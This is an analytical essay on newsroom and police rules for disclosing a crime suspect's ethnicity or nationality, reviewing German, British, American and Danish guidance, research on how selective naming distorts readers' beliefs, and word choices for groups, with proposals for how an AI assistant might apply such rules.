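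The man whom the small-town police arrested for assault acted alone, nobody was badly hurt, and the local paper plans a short report on a single incident. He used no clan or foreign network, and his past has no known bearing on the case. None of the conditions applies, so the editor should leave out his nationality, even though the police gave it to the paper and readers will ask. If a judge then detains him because he could flee to his home country, the editor has a reason to include his nationality, since the decision makes little sense without it. It would belong in the sentence about the judge, not in the headline.

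If the victim dies and prosecutors treat the case as murder, the paper may give the suspect's nationality straight away, even if it has no bearing on the crime. The seriousness of the crime replaces the connection that the old rule required. This is the weakest part of the council's guidance, because it allows selective naming in the stories that frighten readers most and that they remember. The guideline covers only minorities, so a paper can follow it and still print "Afghan" in reports on Afghan murder suspects while leaving out the nationality of German ones.

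Schader-Stiftung's *Offener Brief der Teilnehmerinnen und Teilnehmer der Tagung „Journalismus auf Augenhöhe“* (2018), from a group of researchers and journalists, raised a different objection, calling the new test an invitation to circular reasoning. Tillmanns's comment that the Freiburg suspect's background was relevant now that the case was "on everyone's lips" illustrates the danger. If talk about a suspect's origin makes it relevant, people who want the press to report it can make it relevant by talking about it enough.

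### American and British newsroom rules

The AP still uses a relevance test. Its reporters may give the race of a suspect at large, whatever that race is, if the police or another credible source has supplied a detailed description. They remove the reference to race once the police have caught the suspect, because nobody is searching any more.

Descriptions of suspects need detail. Nieman Watchdog (2008) argued that a description consisting only of "African American" turns a whole population into suspects and hardly helps anyone find the right man. It recommended asking the police for a more precise description instead of banning any mention of race.

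The Radio Television Digital News Association, which represents American broadcast journalists, is more concerned with accuracy. Its *Guidelines for Racial Identification*, updated in February 2026, warn that a race given by police at the scene may be a best guess. Journalists should confirm it with the person or family, and consider leaving it out if they can't. They shouldn't infer race from a name or neighbourhood. Emergency alerts, such as those for abducted children, are an exception because speed matters more. The association has no equivalent of the AP's rule on removing the description after an arrest.

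The AP's criminal justice chapter contains a similar warning about early police accounts and discourages using mug shots, according to Poynter (2024). A photograph shows a suspect's apparent race even if the text doesn't mention it, so a rule that covers only words is incomplete. The AP has also stopped naming suspects in minor crime stories, the short, unusual items it picks up from member papers. Reporters rarely follow up on these stories, and an arrest can stay linked to someone's name online long after a prosecutor has dropped the case.

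AP treats mental illness much as it treats race. Reporters mention it only if it is clearly pertinent and they have a proper source for the diagnosis. A neighbour's remark that the suspect "seemed crazy" meets neither condition.

Most British newspapers have agreed to follow the Editors' Code. Under Clause 12, they must leave out a person's race, colour, religion, gender identity, sexual orientation, illness or disability unless it is genuinely relevant to the story. The clause protects individuals, not groups, which limits who can complain. Nationality isn't on the list, so British editors are freer than German ones to say what country a suspect comes from, even where most readers would take it as a sign of ethnicity.

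### British police and the move towards disclosure

Editors can only print what they know, and in Britain the argument has shifted to what the police release. In July 2024 a teenager killed three girls in Southport. The police didn't release information about him, false rumours spread, and riots followed in England and Northern Ireland. When a car hit football fans in Liverpool in May 2025, the same force quickly announced that it had arrested a white British man. The BBC's *Police told they can reveal suspects' ethnicity in high-profile cases* describes both cases, and a third in Nuneaton, where the party Reform UK accused the police of hiding the immigration status of two men charged over the alleged rape of a child.

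New interim guidance followed on 13 August 2025. The College of Policing's *Forces encouraged to disclose ethnicity and nationality in specific cases* (2025) explains that when a suspect is charged in a high-profile or sensitive case, police in England and Wales should confirm the suspect's ethnicity or nationality if there is a policing purpose, a risk to public safety such as rising tension, false information that causes tension, or strong interest from the media or social media. Immigration status remains a matter for the Home Office.

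The Society of Editors, which represents British news editors, welcomed the change because rumours spread when the police don't release information (Meadows, 2025, *SoE welcomes new national guidance for disclosing suspects’ details*). Anti-racism campaigners called the change "inhumane" in Morning Star's *New police guidance to release suspects' ethnicity ‘inhumane’*. Dal Babu, a former senior officer in London, warned that people would come to expect the information every time and speculate whenever the police withheld it.

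Babu is right to worry, because if the police announce that a suspect is white to quash a rumour, their silence about the next suspect looks like a hint. German police had made a similar announcement in 2017, when they tweeted that a driver in Heidelberg was a German "WITHOUT a migration background".

The Spectator's *The police guidance on revealing ethnicity does not go far enough* (2025) argued that police should disclose more rather than less, giving ethnicity and nationality whenever they publicise a charge, with rare exceptions. With 43 forces using their own discretion, it argued, similar cases would be treated differently and each difference would lead to new claims of a cover-up. It also criticised the guidance for ignoring arrests, which is when most rumours start.

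A permanent version replaced the interim text on 23 February 2026, according to Police Professional's *New guidance on sharing information with the public* (2026). Under College of Policing's *Arrests, charges and judicial outcomes*, police may now consider giving a suspect's ethnicity or nationality on arrest in high-profile or sensitive cases, and should confirm it on charge. A senior officer decides and must record the reasons. Forces still "will not routinely confirm" these details, according to College of Policing's *New guidance to provide consistency in information given by police*. The British police therefore now have their own public-interest test. It shares a problem with the German test, because enough speculation can create the grounds for disclosure.

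### Bavaria, Denmark and the "Bristol extremist"

From October 2025, Bavaria's interior ministry told police that they should normally give the nationality of suspects and victims. The German Press Council's *Nationalitätennennung durch die Polizei* (2025) objected that routinely naming nationality could strengthen prejudice against whole groups, and reminded editors that they still had to weigh each case themselves.

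Ishøy (2026), in *Voldelig sommer*, an article for the tabloid B.T., asked three Danish police districts about suspects in several violent incidents that summer. All three replied that they neither record nor disclose ethnicity. The national police had told districts in November 2025 that releasing it would breach European data protection law. Two law professors disagreed, saying that ethnicity alone doesn't identify anybody, though they accepted that it might when combined with other details.

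One district did say that its suspect was a Danish citizen, and B.T. then found that he had another ethnic background. Both facts were correct, but each alone would have given readers a different idea of him. Ishøy judged ethnicity by whether names sounded foreign or belonged to "a Jens or a Peter", a crude test that the broadcast association's American guidelines would rule out.

In October 2026 the BBC ran the headline "Bristol extremist who attempted to become IS martyr jailed". The man, Mohamed Mohamoud, was born in Somalia, moved to Britain in 2020 and tried to join Islamic State by travelling back to Somalia. Cottee (2026) called the headline seriously misleading in *Why is the BBC hiding the backgrounds of terrorists?* and argued that it should have been possible to describe him as a Somali migrant.

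Under the German guidelines, his origin clearly belongs in the article, since the crime was terrorism and his journey is hard to follow without it. Whether it belongs in the headline is less clear, because the council counts undue prominence there as a reason against mention. But the BBC's editors put another origin in its place rather than just omitting it, much as the Toledo paper did with its directions. "Convicted man" or "would-be IS fighter" would have avoided the problem. Cottee's title claims an intention to hide something, which one headline can't establish, and local newsrooms use the name of the town all the time.

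### The arguments over disclosure

People who favour disclosure are right that a newspaper can no longer keep a suspect's origin private by leaving it out. When thousands of people are discussing a case online, readers will hear something about the suspect's origin, and it may be false. This argument is much weaker for the small-town assault, because hardly anyone is discussing it and the paper would often be telling readers something they would otherwise never have heard or wondered about.

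Opponents are right that mentioning a suspect's group harms people who did nothing. A newspaper that prints one Afghan's nationality affects how readers see other Afghans, and the press council cites research suggesting that such mentions can worsen attitudes towards the groups named. But silence isn't always kinder. In Liverpool, the police disclosed that their suspect was white and British to quash rumours of a terrorist attack.

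Much therefore depends on whether a newsroom or police force can apply its rule evenly. A rule of always naming the group is easy to apply evenly, and a relevance test is fair if editors also apply it to suspects from the majority. The German and British public-interest tests fall between these two and rely on discretion, which attracts suspicion from both sides. For ordinary crimes, the relevance test still seems the best of the four, with an exception when a false rumour about a suspect is already spreading and a confirmed fact would correct it.

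### What an assistant should volunteer

Like the relevance test, the other newsroom rules suit an assistant only when it chooses which facts to include, as in a summary or a drafted report. The press council's view that curiosity doesn't justify mentioning a group makes sense for an editor addressing a whole town, but when a curious user asks about a suspect's group, the assistant should answer from reliable sources.

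An assistant can also have a stricter default than a newspaper about mentioning a suspect's group, because a user who wants to know a nationality that a summary left out can ask and get it seconds later. The reader of a printed paper has to look elsewhere, and may well end up on the sort of page that German editors were worried about.

The German guidance is a good model for the form of a clause. It has a default, a list of conditions and an example for each, which is close to how OpenAI already writes its Model Spec. A clause for an assistant might read:

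> When writing or summarising news about a crime, leave out a suspect's ethnicity, religion, nationality or illness unless it helps explain the event. Include it if it bears on the motive or method, if a court or the police acted on it, if the police are seeking the person and have given a detailed description, or if it corrects a false rumour that is part of the story. Treat majority and minority suspects alike. If the user asks, say what reliable sources report.

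This version drops the German condition on serious crimes, because a suspect's nationality explains a murder no better than it explains a theft. It would also need different examples. Each of the council's seven conditions comes with a case in which the paper may mention the group, and a model trained only on those cases could learn to mention it nearly every time. The examples should include the small-town assault, with the nationality left out, and the Brooklyn kidnapping, where leaving out the description was the mistake. Two stories that differ only in whether the suspect is German or Afghan would show what treating people alike means.

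An assistant needs to apply some newsroom rules more carefully than a newspaper does. The AP's reporters remove a racial description after an arrest, but older versions of the story stay online. An assistant that finds one may repeat the description as if the police were still searching, so it should check for a later report first.

An assistant may also know a suspect's name but nothing about the person's origin. If the user asks whether the suspect is a foreigner and no reliable source has reported it, the assistant should say that it doesn't know rather than guess from the name.

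## What naming or omitting a suspect's group does to readers

Selective naming can mislead readers even when every article is accurate. In an invented city of 900,000 locals and 100,000 immigrants, 1,800 locals (0.2%) and 400 immigrants (0.4%) commit a crime in one year. Immigrants therefore offend at twice the local rate and make up 18% of offenders.

The city's newspapers report all 2,200 cases, but they give the offender's origin in only 10% of cases involving locals and in 50% of those involving immigrants. They therefore identify 180 offenders as locals and 200 as immigrants, so immigrants are 53% of the offenders whose origin readers know. A reader who treats the identified offenders as typical and knows the size of each group will conclude that immigrants offend at ten times the local rate.

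The apparent ratio is the true ratio multiplied by how much more often the papers name one group than the other, here 2 × 5 = 10. A group with the same crime rate as everyone else would look five times as criminal in these papers.

| What the papers do | Locals named | Immigrants named | Immigrants' share of those named | Apparent ratio of offending rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name 10% of locals and 50% of immigrants | 180 | 200 | 53% | 10 |
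| Name everyone | 1,800 | 400 | 18% | 2 |
| Name 10% of each group | 180 | 40 | 18% | 2 |
| Name no one | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Name everyone, but report only 10% of locals' crimes and 20% of immigrants' | 180 | 80 | 31% | 4 |

Readers get the correct ratio if papers always name an offender's group, or if they name it for every tenth offender regardless of origin. The ratio is distorted when papers treat groups unevenly. In the last row, the papers name every offender's group but choose their stories unevenly, and the apparent ratio is still twice the true one.

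When news reports omit suspects' groups, readers can't learn the ratio of immigrant to local offenders from them, so they keep whatever belief they already had. Someone who assumes that half of the city's offenders are immigrants believes, in effect, that immigrants offend at nine times the local rate.

Some readers also assume that a paper that leaves out an offender's origin must be hiding that the offender is an immigrant. Under the selective rule they would usually be wrong, because only 200 of the 1,820 unlabelled offenders (11%) are immigrants. But they can't learn this from the paper.

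### Uneven naming in practice

German television comes close to the worst case in the table. In 2024 a quarter of its crime reports gave the suspect's nationality, residence status or family origins, and in 94.6% of those the suspect was a foreigner or had a migrant background. Logan's *German media disproportionately cover crimes where suspect is “foreign”* takes these figures from a study by the journalism professor Thomas Hestermann. Hestermann also found that German media cover violent crimes by foreigners far more often than the police statistics would justify, according to DW's *German media bias falsely inflates crime by foreigners* (2025).

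People who aren't journalists also mention a suspect's origin more often when the suspect is an immigrant, so hostile editors are probably not the only cause. Ruhr University Bochum (2025) described experiments in which Americans read an invented FBI press release and summarised it for a news article. The release listed the suspect's age, sex, height, weight, clothing and country of origin. For some participants the country was the United States, and for others it was one of ten countries that many immigrants come from, such as Mexico, India or Vietnam. Participants mentioned the origin more than three times as often when the suspect was an immigrant.

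They also mentioned minority membership more often in positive contexts, which suggests that they were mentioning whatever seemed unusual rather than trying to make immigrants look bad. The effect on readers is much the same whatever the motive. Writers with this habit would make the invented city's true ratio of 2 look like more than 6.

### The Dresden newspaper's change of rule

In July 2016, the *Sächsische Zeitung* began naming every suspect's origin. This created a natural experiment, a real change that affects some people and not others, much as if a researcher had assigned it. Keita, Renault and Valette (2024) used it in *The Usual Suspects* to study how the policy affected people's views on immigration.

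The researchers first checked whether the *Sächsische Zeitung* had done what it promised. They collected 402,819 articles about crime, published in 25 German newspapers between 2014 and 2018, and searched them for words that indicate a person's origin. After July 2016, the share of articles with such a word rose by about eight percentage points more at the *Sächsische Zeitung* than at the other newspapers. Most of the increase came from articles that identified people as German. The newspaper's tone, its mix of crimes and the share of its articles about violent crime didn't change relative to the other newspapers, so the naming rule seems to have been the only thing that changed.

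Keita and colleagues measured people's concern about immigration with the German Socio-Economic Panel, which surveys the same households every year. About a third of the German citizens in the sample said they were very concerned. The survey doesn't record which newspaper anyone reads, so they used the paper's share of newspaper sales in each district before the change. That share was zero in most of Germany and reached 70% in parts of Saxony. They then compared how concern changed after July 2016 in districts where the paper sold well and districts where it didn't.

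Concern fell where the newspaper sold well, and it hadn't been falling there before the change. The estimates imply that if the paper's market share in a district rose from zero to 100%, the share of very concerned people would fall by 4 to 9 percentage points, depending on the controls. At a 70% market share, the fall would be 3 to 6 points. Worries about health, the environment and the economy didn't change, so a general shift in local mood is a less likely explanation. Support for the anti-immigration party AfD also fell. The effect on concern was more than three times as large among people who hadn't finished high school as among those who had.

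Keita and colleagues offer an explanation that closely follows the arithmetic of the invented city. Readers can't observe crime rates, so they estimate them from the news. Before the change, Germans made up a far smaller share of the suspects whose origin newspapers gave than they did of suspects in the police statistics. Labelling more Germans brought the two shares closer together. Readers may also have stopped assuming that an unlabelled suspect was a foreigner.

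The same readers became *more* concerned about crime. The economists think people began to see crime as a problem in itself once they blamed immigrants less for it. An editor could reasonably see this as a drawback of the rule, because the paper was reporting as much crime as before.

### How far to trust the Dresden result

Keita and colleagues put the persuasion rate at about 2.6%. A persuasion rate is the share of people who change their view because of a message, among those it reached who weren't already convinced. Their figure resembles estimates for another newsroom rule, the AP's ban on the term "illegal immigrant", but they calculated it oddly. They took the effect of a nine-point increase in the paper's market share, about 0.6 percentage points, and divided it by the 68% of Germans who read any newspaper, then by the 34% who were very concerned about immigration.

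But a nine-point increase in one paper's sales doesn't reach 68% of the population. If the calculation used the effect of a district reading only the *Sächsische Zeitung*, it would give 19% to 38%, which seems far too large for a change in labelling. Part of the excess could come from people who heard about the stories from readers. In a 2021 draft, Keita and colleagues gave a range of 2.6 to 11. The direction of the effect is more believable than any of these estimates of its size.

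The word lists also misclassify some articles. The team read more than 900 articles by hand and found that, for 72% of the relevant ones, the software had correctly identified whether the offender's origin appeared. It accepted any form of the word "deutsch", so an article about a German victim could be counted as naming a German offender. When the economists counted only articles that also contained a word such as "perpetrator", the increase was about two points instead of eight. These errors make the explanation for the fall in concern less certain, but they don't affect the fall itself, because the main comparison between districts uses sales figures and survey answers, not word counts.

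A more serious weakness is that only one newspaper changed its rule. In the simplest comparison with the rest of Germany, concern about immigration rose more where the paper sold well. The economists found a fall only when they compared districts within the same region in the same month. They had good reason to do so, because refugees were arriving and the AfD was growing at different speeds in different regions. The result also held within Saxony alone, though the estimate was less precise. Still, the finding depends on a fairly small part of eastern Germany.

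The *Sächsische Zeitung* leans left and announced that it wanted to protect minorities from rumours. Keita and colleagues warn that a newspaper with an anti-immigration agenda could misuse the same rule. They couldn't isolate the effect of identifying suspects as foreign, because the *Zeitung*'s treatment of foreigners changed too little, but their rough estimates suggest that doing so increases concern. Their result therefore supports stating the nationality of German suspects as well as foreign ones, but not stating it more often for foreigners alone, even though a newspaper could also call that disclosing more.

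### Swiss crime coverage and the minaret vote

If labelling the majority reduces concern about immigrants, over-reporting crimes by immigrants should increase it. In November 2009 Swiss voters banned the building of minarets, with 57.6% in favour. Polls had predicted that the ban would be comfortably defeated, and the country had only four minarets. The Swiss People's Party, which started the initiative, linked Islam to terrorism and violence in its campaign.

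Couttenier, Hatte and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Muslim Voting and Media Coverage of Immigrant Crimes*, compared twelve newspapers with police records of killings and attempted killings. Over 2009 and 2010, at least one of the papers covered 85 of 235 foreign offenders (36%) but only 53 of 272 Swiss ones (19%). Foreigners committed these crimes about three times as often as Swiss citizens (6.9 against 2.2 per 100,000 residents), but a reader who counted the offenders in the news would have put the ratio at nearly six.

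The bias varied a lot between papers and over time. *Le Temps* and the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* were only 16% more likely to cover a foreign offender than a Swiss one, while the French edition of the tabloid *20 Minutes* was 334% more likely. In the three months before the vote, being foreign raised an offender's chance of coverage to as much as five times the normal level. The difference shrank again after the vote. Editors seem to have followed the campaign, which made crimes by foreigners look newsworthy.

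It is hard to tell whether such coverage changes votes, because people who dislike immigration may choose newspapers that report a lot of immigrant crime. To address this, Couttenier and colleagues used the fact that newspapers are more likely to cover crimes near their offices. If foreigners happened to commit more killings than usual near a newspaper's office in 2009, its readers in distant towns saw more reports of immigrant crime than other newspapers' readers did, for reasons unrelated to their views on immigration.

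Across 1,980 municipalities, those where people read such papers voted more strongly for the ban. Killings near the offices in the three months *after* the vote didn't predict the result, and neither did killings near the offices of papers that residents didn't read. Both checks make coincidence less likely, though the link between these chance differences and coverage only just met the usual rule of thumb for strength.

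The economists estimate that without the bias 53.5% would have voted for the ban, about four points fewer than did, so it would still have passed. The exact number is uncertain because the estimate applies differences between towns to a whole country.

An earlier version of the work also simulated a law forbidding newspapers to give an offender's nationality. Support would have been 52.6% under such a law, according to the economists' summary on VoxEU. The estimate seems to favor omitting nationalities, but Swiss papers kept naming them, so nobody observed what readers would have assumed if the papers had left them out.

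None of the 454 articles in the sample mentioned an offender's religion, although the vote was about Islam. Readers apparently connected the offenders' nationality with Islam themselves. A rule like Clause 12 of the British Editors' Code, which covers religion but not nationality, would not have changed any of these articles.

### What viewers fill in

Television experiments give a more direct idea of what people assume about a suspect's group when a report omits it. For *Prime Suspects*, Gilliam and Iyengar paid 2,331 residents of the Los Angeles area $15 each in the mid-1990s to watch a 15-minute local newscast. Some saw a murder report with a photograph of either a Black or a white suspect. The researchers used the same face for both and changed the skin colour digitally. Others saw the report without any suspect, and a control group saw no crime story.

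Viewers who saw the Black suspect became more supportive of the death penalty and mandatory sentences, and more inclined to accept racial stereotypes. Their fear of crime, however, depended more on their own circumstances, such as where they lived and whether they had been victims, than on the newscast.

More than 60% of the viewers who saw no suspect later recalled seeing one, and 70% of those remembered him as Black. About four in ten of the viewers shown no suspect therefore falsely remembered a Black one. By the researchers' count of local newscasts, at most about 45% of the murder suspects shown in Los Angeles were Black, so the viewers' false memories exaggerated even the share shown on television.

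The questionnaire probably encouraged this by asking for the race, age and gender of "the suspect in the story", and some viewers may have guessed just to fill in the form. But a guess still shows what someone assumes, and newspaper readers also have to guess when an article omits the suspect's group.

A University of Illinois news release describes other experiments with similar results. When heavy news viewers saw several suspects whose race they couldn't identify, they seemed to respond as if the suspects were Black. They became more supportive of the death penalty and less willing to believe that Black people face structural barriers. So leaving out race may do little to weaken a stereotype that an audience already holds firmly. It is harder to say how well this applies to a small German town, since these viewers had watched years of American crime news.

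Photographs of suspects can harm individuals as well as a group's reputation. *Race and crime in the news* reports an experiment in which white participants read short crime stories with photographs of the suspects and later tried to identify them. They wrongly picked people of the suspect's race more often than people of another race. An innocent person of the suspect's race is therefore more likely than others to be mistaken for the suspect, which further supports the AP's reluctance to publish mug shots.

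Most of this research examines how white people react. NC State's *Depictions of Race on TV News Can Influence Perception of Police* (2015) described an experiment with edited newscasts that each contained seven stories about criminal suspects. The experiment found that the way television depicts race can strongly influence how much non-white viewers support the police. A rule based only on the majority's prejudices does not account for these effects on minority viewers.

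### Accurate figures can also backfire

Hetey and Eberhardt (2014), in *Racial Disparities in Incarceration*, found a case where information about a large disparity made people less willing to support reform. Accurate information about all groups may therefore not always be the remedy that the studies so far would suggest.

In the spring of 2012, a researcher approached white voters at a train station near San Francisco. Under California's "three strikes" law at the time, a third felony could bring a life sentence even if it was only shoplifting, and campaigners were collecting signatures to soften the law. Sixty-two voters watched a 40-second video of 80 mug shots. In one version, 25% of the faces were Black, roughly the proportion in the state's prisons. In the other, 45% were Black, roughly the proportion among people imprisoned under the three-strikes law. The voters could then sign the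 real petition. Both groups considered the law too harsh, but 52% of those who saw the first version signed, compared with 27% of those who saw the second.

These percentages represent 15 of 29 people and 9 of 33. The result is barely significant (p = 0.049), and one more signature in the second group would have made it non-significant. The researchers stopped recruiting when the campaign had enough signatures, which was a reasonable practical decision but left them with a very small sample.

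Their second experiment is stronger. They told 164 white New Yorkers that the state's prison population was either 40% or 60% Black, then asked whether they would have signed a petition against stop-and-frisk, a police programme of street searches. A third of those given the 40% figure said yes, compared with 12% of those given the 60% figure. People who read the higher figure were also more worried about crime, which seems to explain part of the difference. But this petition was hypothetical, and saying you would sign is weaker evidence than a real signature.

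*Structurally unjust* reviews later studies in which white Americans saw evidence of racial disparities in criminal justice without an explanation of the causes. In some studies the evidence had no effect on the policies people favoured, and in others it made people more punitive. These results suggest that showing people a disparity without explaining it doesn't reliably persuade them that something is unfair, and sometimes has the opposite effect.

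People already have a figure in mind, which weakens the case for leaving such figures out. In a pilot study by Hetey and Eberhardt, participants thought that 57% of American prisoners were Black, when the true figure was just under 40%. The accurate number would have been lower than most of them believed.

### Whether naming the group wins trust

Editors who want to name suspects' groups more often frequently argue that omitting them destroys trust. They say this with more confidence than the evidence supports. In a 2015 Forsa survey, 44% of respondents said the German press was partly or wholly lying to them, but they could have had many reasons for thinking so.

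The *Sächsische Zeitung*'s survey of its subscribers in early 2016 found more trust in the media than the paper's change of rule suggests. Twice as many subscribers rejected as believed the idea that the media were shielding foreign offenders. Two thirds rated the paper good or very good, and three quarters said their trust in it hadn't changed since the refugee crisis began. Keita and colleagues, who report these answers, also found that the new rule had no visible effect on the paper's circulation, which kept declining as before. If the omissions had been driving many people away, some might have come back once the omissions stopped. But subscribers are a poor sample for judging how readers reacted to the omissions, because the angriest readers may already have cancelled.

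In a small experiment on credibility, about 260 people read articles about crimes in which the suspect was German, foreign or of unstated nationality. Xenophobic participants found the articles especially credible when the suspect was foreign, while participants with little xenophobia tended to react the other way. These findings come from a summary by the researcher who ran the experiment, published by the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre on digital society.

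If this holds outside the experiment, identifying suspects as foreign gains a newspaper credibility with some readers and loses it with others. It also means credibility is a bad guide to whether a rule is fair, because the xenophobic readers based their trust on whether an article matched their existing beliefs, not on how complete it was. A newspaper that sought their approval would end up stating the nationality of foreign suspects and omitting it for Germans, which is the selective rule from the invented city.

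None of this disproves the argument about trust, because a laboratory experiment can't easily reproduce what happened after Cologne, when readers discovered that most papers had left out the same important fact. An ordinary burglary report is a different situation, and newsrooms shouldn't use evidence about one to set the rule for the other.

### Why the findings seem to conflict

In Dresden, more naming of suspects' nationalities went with less concern about immigrants, and most of the additional suspects the newspaper identified were German. In Los Angeles, researchers showed each viewer a single suspect, and viewers became more punitive when he was Black. These results are compatible because the suspects came from different groups. The Swiss results also fit, since newspapers there overrepresented foreign offenders relative to Swiss ones.

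The findings on leaving out a suspect's group are harder to reconcile. The Swiss simulation suggests that omitting it would have reduced hostility, but many of the Los Angeles viewers who were shown no suspect remembered one who fit a stereotype. Probably both can happen. Omission removes a misleading set of labels, which should help where papers have been very selective about using them, but it doesn't change what readers already believe. The studies also measured different things, since the Swiss one looked at a vote after months of news and the Los Angeles one tested memory within the hour.

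Hetey and Eberhardt gave participants a group's share of prisoners without explaining how it came about. Naming suspects' groups at the same rate for every group leaves a similar gap. Readers get the right impression of how often each group offends, but they don't learn why, and some will supply their own explanation.

### One rule for every group

Most of the harm comes from uneven naming, so an assistant should apply the same rule to every group, including the majority. This is harder than it sounds, because even the relevance test can lead papers to name groups unevenly. An immigrant's origin more often helps to explain the event, for instance if an agency wants to deport the suspect. Suppose that in the invented city, origin helps to explain the event for 5% of immigrant suspects and 1% of local suspects. The papers would then identify 20 suspects as immigrants and 18 as locals, and the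 apparent ratio would again be 10.

The relevance test would reduce the number of labels from 380 to 38, leaving readers less to build a false impression on, so it is still a reasonable default. But neutral wording doesn't guarantee a fair outcome. A company needs to count how often its model names each group, as well as check that the model treats suspects alike when they differ only in their group.

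An assistant can easily name suspects' origins unevenly, even if it has no prejudice of its own. Much of its training text was written by people with the habit that the Bochum researchers found, and the assistant may well have picked it up. It can also copy the unevenness from its sources. Suppose a user asks for a digest of the week's crime news, and the assistant finds twenty articles, of which five identify a foreigner and one identifies a German. If it keeps every label, the digest will suggest that foreigners committed most of the crimes. The assistant can't label the other fourteen suspects, because the articles don't give their origins, so it's better to leave out the labels that explain nothing.

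Some users will ask for a total, such as how many of this year's attackers in the news were foreigners. An assistant that counts the labels in its search results will repeat the newspapers' error and make it seem more authoritative by giving a number. It should instead use police or court figures and explain that news reports are a poor sample.

If a user asks whether immigrants commit most of the crime in the invented city, a refusal leaves the user to guess, like the viewers who saw no suspect. The correct answer is no, since immigrants commit 18% of it, although they offend at twice the local rate. The reply should include both numbers, because the share alone omits the higher rate, and the rate alone could suggest that immigrants commit most of the crime.

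## Choosing the words for a group

The man arrested for assault in the small town may hold a Syrian passport, have been born in Lebanon and call himself a Kurd. An editor who decides to mention his background still has to choose a word, and each choice will give readers a slightly different picture of him. If he means to stay, "immigrant" also fits. Poynter reported that the AP added or revised 20 entries on immigration in 2022 and explained how an immigrant differs from a migrant. An immigrant normally intends to settle, while a migrant may still be on the move.

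### The group's own name and the precise name

Stylebooks mostly start from the name people use for themselves. In June 2020 the AP began capitalising "Black" because it said the capital conveys a shared history and identity, whereas lowercase "black" is just a colour. A month later it decided to keep "white" lowercase. It said that white people generally don't share one history or the experience of discrimination over skin colour, and that a capital might lend legitimacy to white supremacists. *The Washington Post* capitalised both.

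The AP's reasoning is defensible, but it rests on claims about the world that some readers reject, and it treats two groups differently in the same sentence. A company that checks its assistant by swapping one group for another would immediately find this difference and have to decide whether it is a fault.

A group's preferred name can also be less precise than the alternatives. "Black" covers both a Nigerian student in Texas and someone whose ancestors were enslaved there. The AP has long advised reporters to name a Native American person's tribe where they can, and the tribe's name is usually both more precise and preferred. According to ACES, the 2026 AP Stylebook also gives weight to people's preferences on whether to use initials in their names, but it tells reporters to call events and venues by the names readers know best, even if a sponsor prefers another.

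Newsrooms can change some terms without readers losing any information. In March 2019, for example, the AP dropped the hyphen from "African American" and "Asian American". Doris Truong explained for Poynter (2019) that the hyphen dated from the 19th century and had been used to mark immigrants as outsiders.

### Nouns, "the" and word order

In its 2019 guidance, the AP also told reporters never to call a person "a black" and to prefer "black people" to "blacks". Unlike the adjective, the noun treats one trait as the whole person.

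In January 2023 the AP extended this reasoning to the word "the". It recommended on Twitter that writers avoid labels such as the poor, the mentally ill, the French, the disabled and the college-educated, which it said were often dehumanising. The French embassy in Washington jokingly renamed itself the Embassy of Frenchness. The AP deleted the post and apologised for the reference to French people. But a spokeswoman explained that the list deliberately included flattering and neutral labels to show that the advice applied to everyone.

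The AP's rule against "the" labels was reasonable for some groups, but the AP stated it for all of them and used "the French" as an example, which made the whole rule look silly. "The French" is the ordinary English name for a people, and hardly anyone hears contempt in it. "The mentally ill," by contrast, lumps together people with very different conditions, and people often use it when discussing what to do about them. If a company trains a model to avoid "the" labels without giving the reason, the model may also replace harmless names like "the French" with awkward substitutes, and it can make this mistake far more often than a press office can.

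Person-first wording puts the person before the condition, as in "a woman with autism", and identity-first wording reverses the order, as in "an autistic woman". When KJZZ (2013), a public radio station in Arizona, asked its audience about immigration terms, a medical editor compared them with her daily work of changing "cancer patients" to "patients with cancer". But many autistic and deaf people prefer identity-first wording because they don't see the trait as separate from themselves. The AP, which published 35 disability-related entries in June 2022 according to Poynter, advises reporters to find out what the person prefers. An assistant often already knows, because a user who writes "I'm autistic" has shown which wording they prefer. An assistant that replies about "people with autism" is correcting the user's description of themselves.

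### Labels that carry a judgement

The AP's most consequential decision was to drop "illegal immigrant" in April 2013. Define American, an advocacy group, had petitioned for the change, arguing that an action can be illegal but a person can't. The AP had defended the term only months earlier. Tom Kent, its deputy editor for standards, wrote in 2012 that "undocumented" could make illegal presence look like "a matter of minor paperwork" (quoted in Quillette, 2025).

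Kathleen Carroll, then the AP's executive editor, gave a different reason from the petitioners' for dropping "illegal immigrant". The AP was getting rid of labels in general. It had just advised reporters to write that someone was "diagnosed with schizophrenia" instead of calling him a schizophrenic, and "illegal immigrant" seemed inconsistent with that. She didn't adopt "undocumented" either, because a person may have documents but lack the right ones. The AP told reporters to use "illegal" for actions, as in "entered the country illegally".

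Other papers set different rules. The *Los Angeles Times* dropped both "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented immigrants" and promised to describe each person's circumstances, while *The Denver Post* used "illegal" only for actions, as KJZZ (2013) reported. The public editor of *The New York Times* didn't expect her paper to ban "illegal immigrant" completely, according to the American Immigration Council's *The Associated Press Stylebook Drops “Illegal Immigrant,” The Times Debates Following Suit*.

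In March 2019, the AP told writers not to use "racially charged" as a euphemism when "racist" is "truly applicable". The AP added that calling something racist needn't involve examining the speaker's motives, as HuffPost reported. Although this advice meant using a judgemental word more often, it fits the 2013 decision. In both cases the AP wanted a plain description of what someone did, and "racially charged" is vague about whether anyone did anything wrong.

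But the writer still has to decide when "racist" is "truly applicable", and people disagree about what counts as racist in a way they don't about "entered illegally". It is safer for an assistant to quote the remark and describe what it claims about the group, and to call it "racist" in its own voice only when there is little doubt, as with a statement that one race is inferior. "Riot" raises a similar problem. In 2020 the AP told writers to choose carefully among "riot", "unrest", "protest" and "uprising", according to Missouri State University (2020).

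Political words can also lose their old meaning while a stylebook is in print. In its 2026 edition the AP stopped calling "woke" slang.

### What the 2013 ban did to readers

The economist Milena Djourelova used the AP's decision as a natural experiment to study whether a single term affects political views (*Persuasion through Slanted Language*, 2023). The ban was abrupt, and some local papers printed a lot of AP copy while others printed almost none. If the wording mattered, views should have changed more where papers relied more on the AP.

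The American Economic Association's *The power of word choice* (2023) reports that "illegal immigrant" virtually disappeared from the AP's own output, while the amount and general tone of its immigration coverage stayed the same.

Djourelova measured how much each outlet relied on the AP by counting articles that contained the word "immigrant" and either credited the AP or copied more than half of their opening text from an AP dispatch of the day before. She needed the second criterion because papers often don't credit the AP, and no more than 60% did so even in articles whose openings were virtually identical to the AP's.

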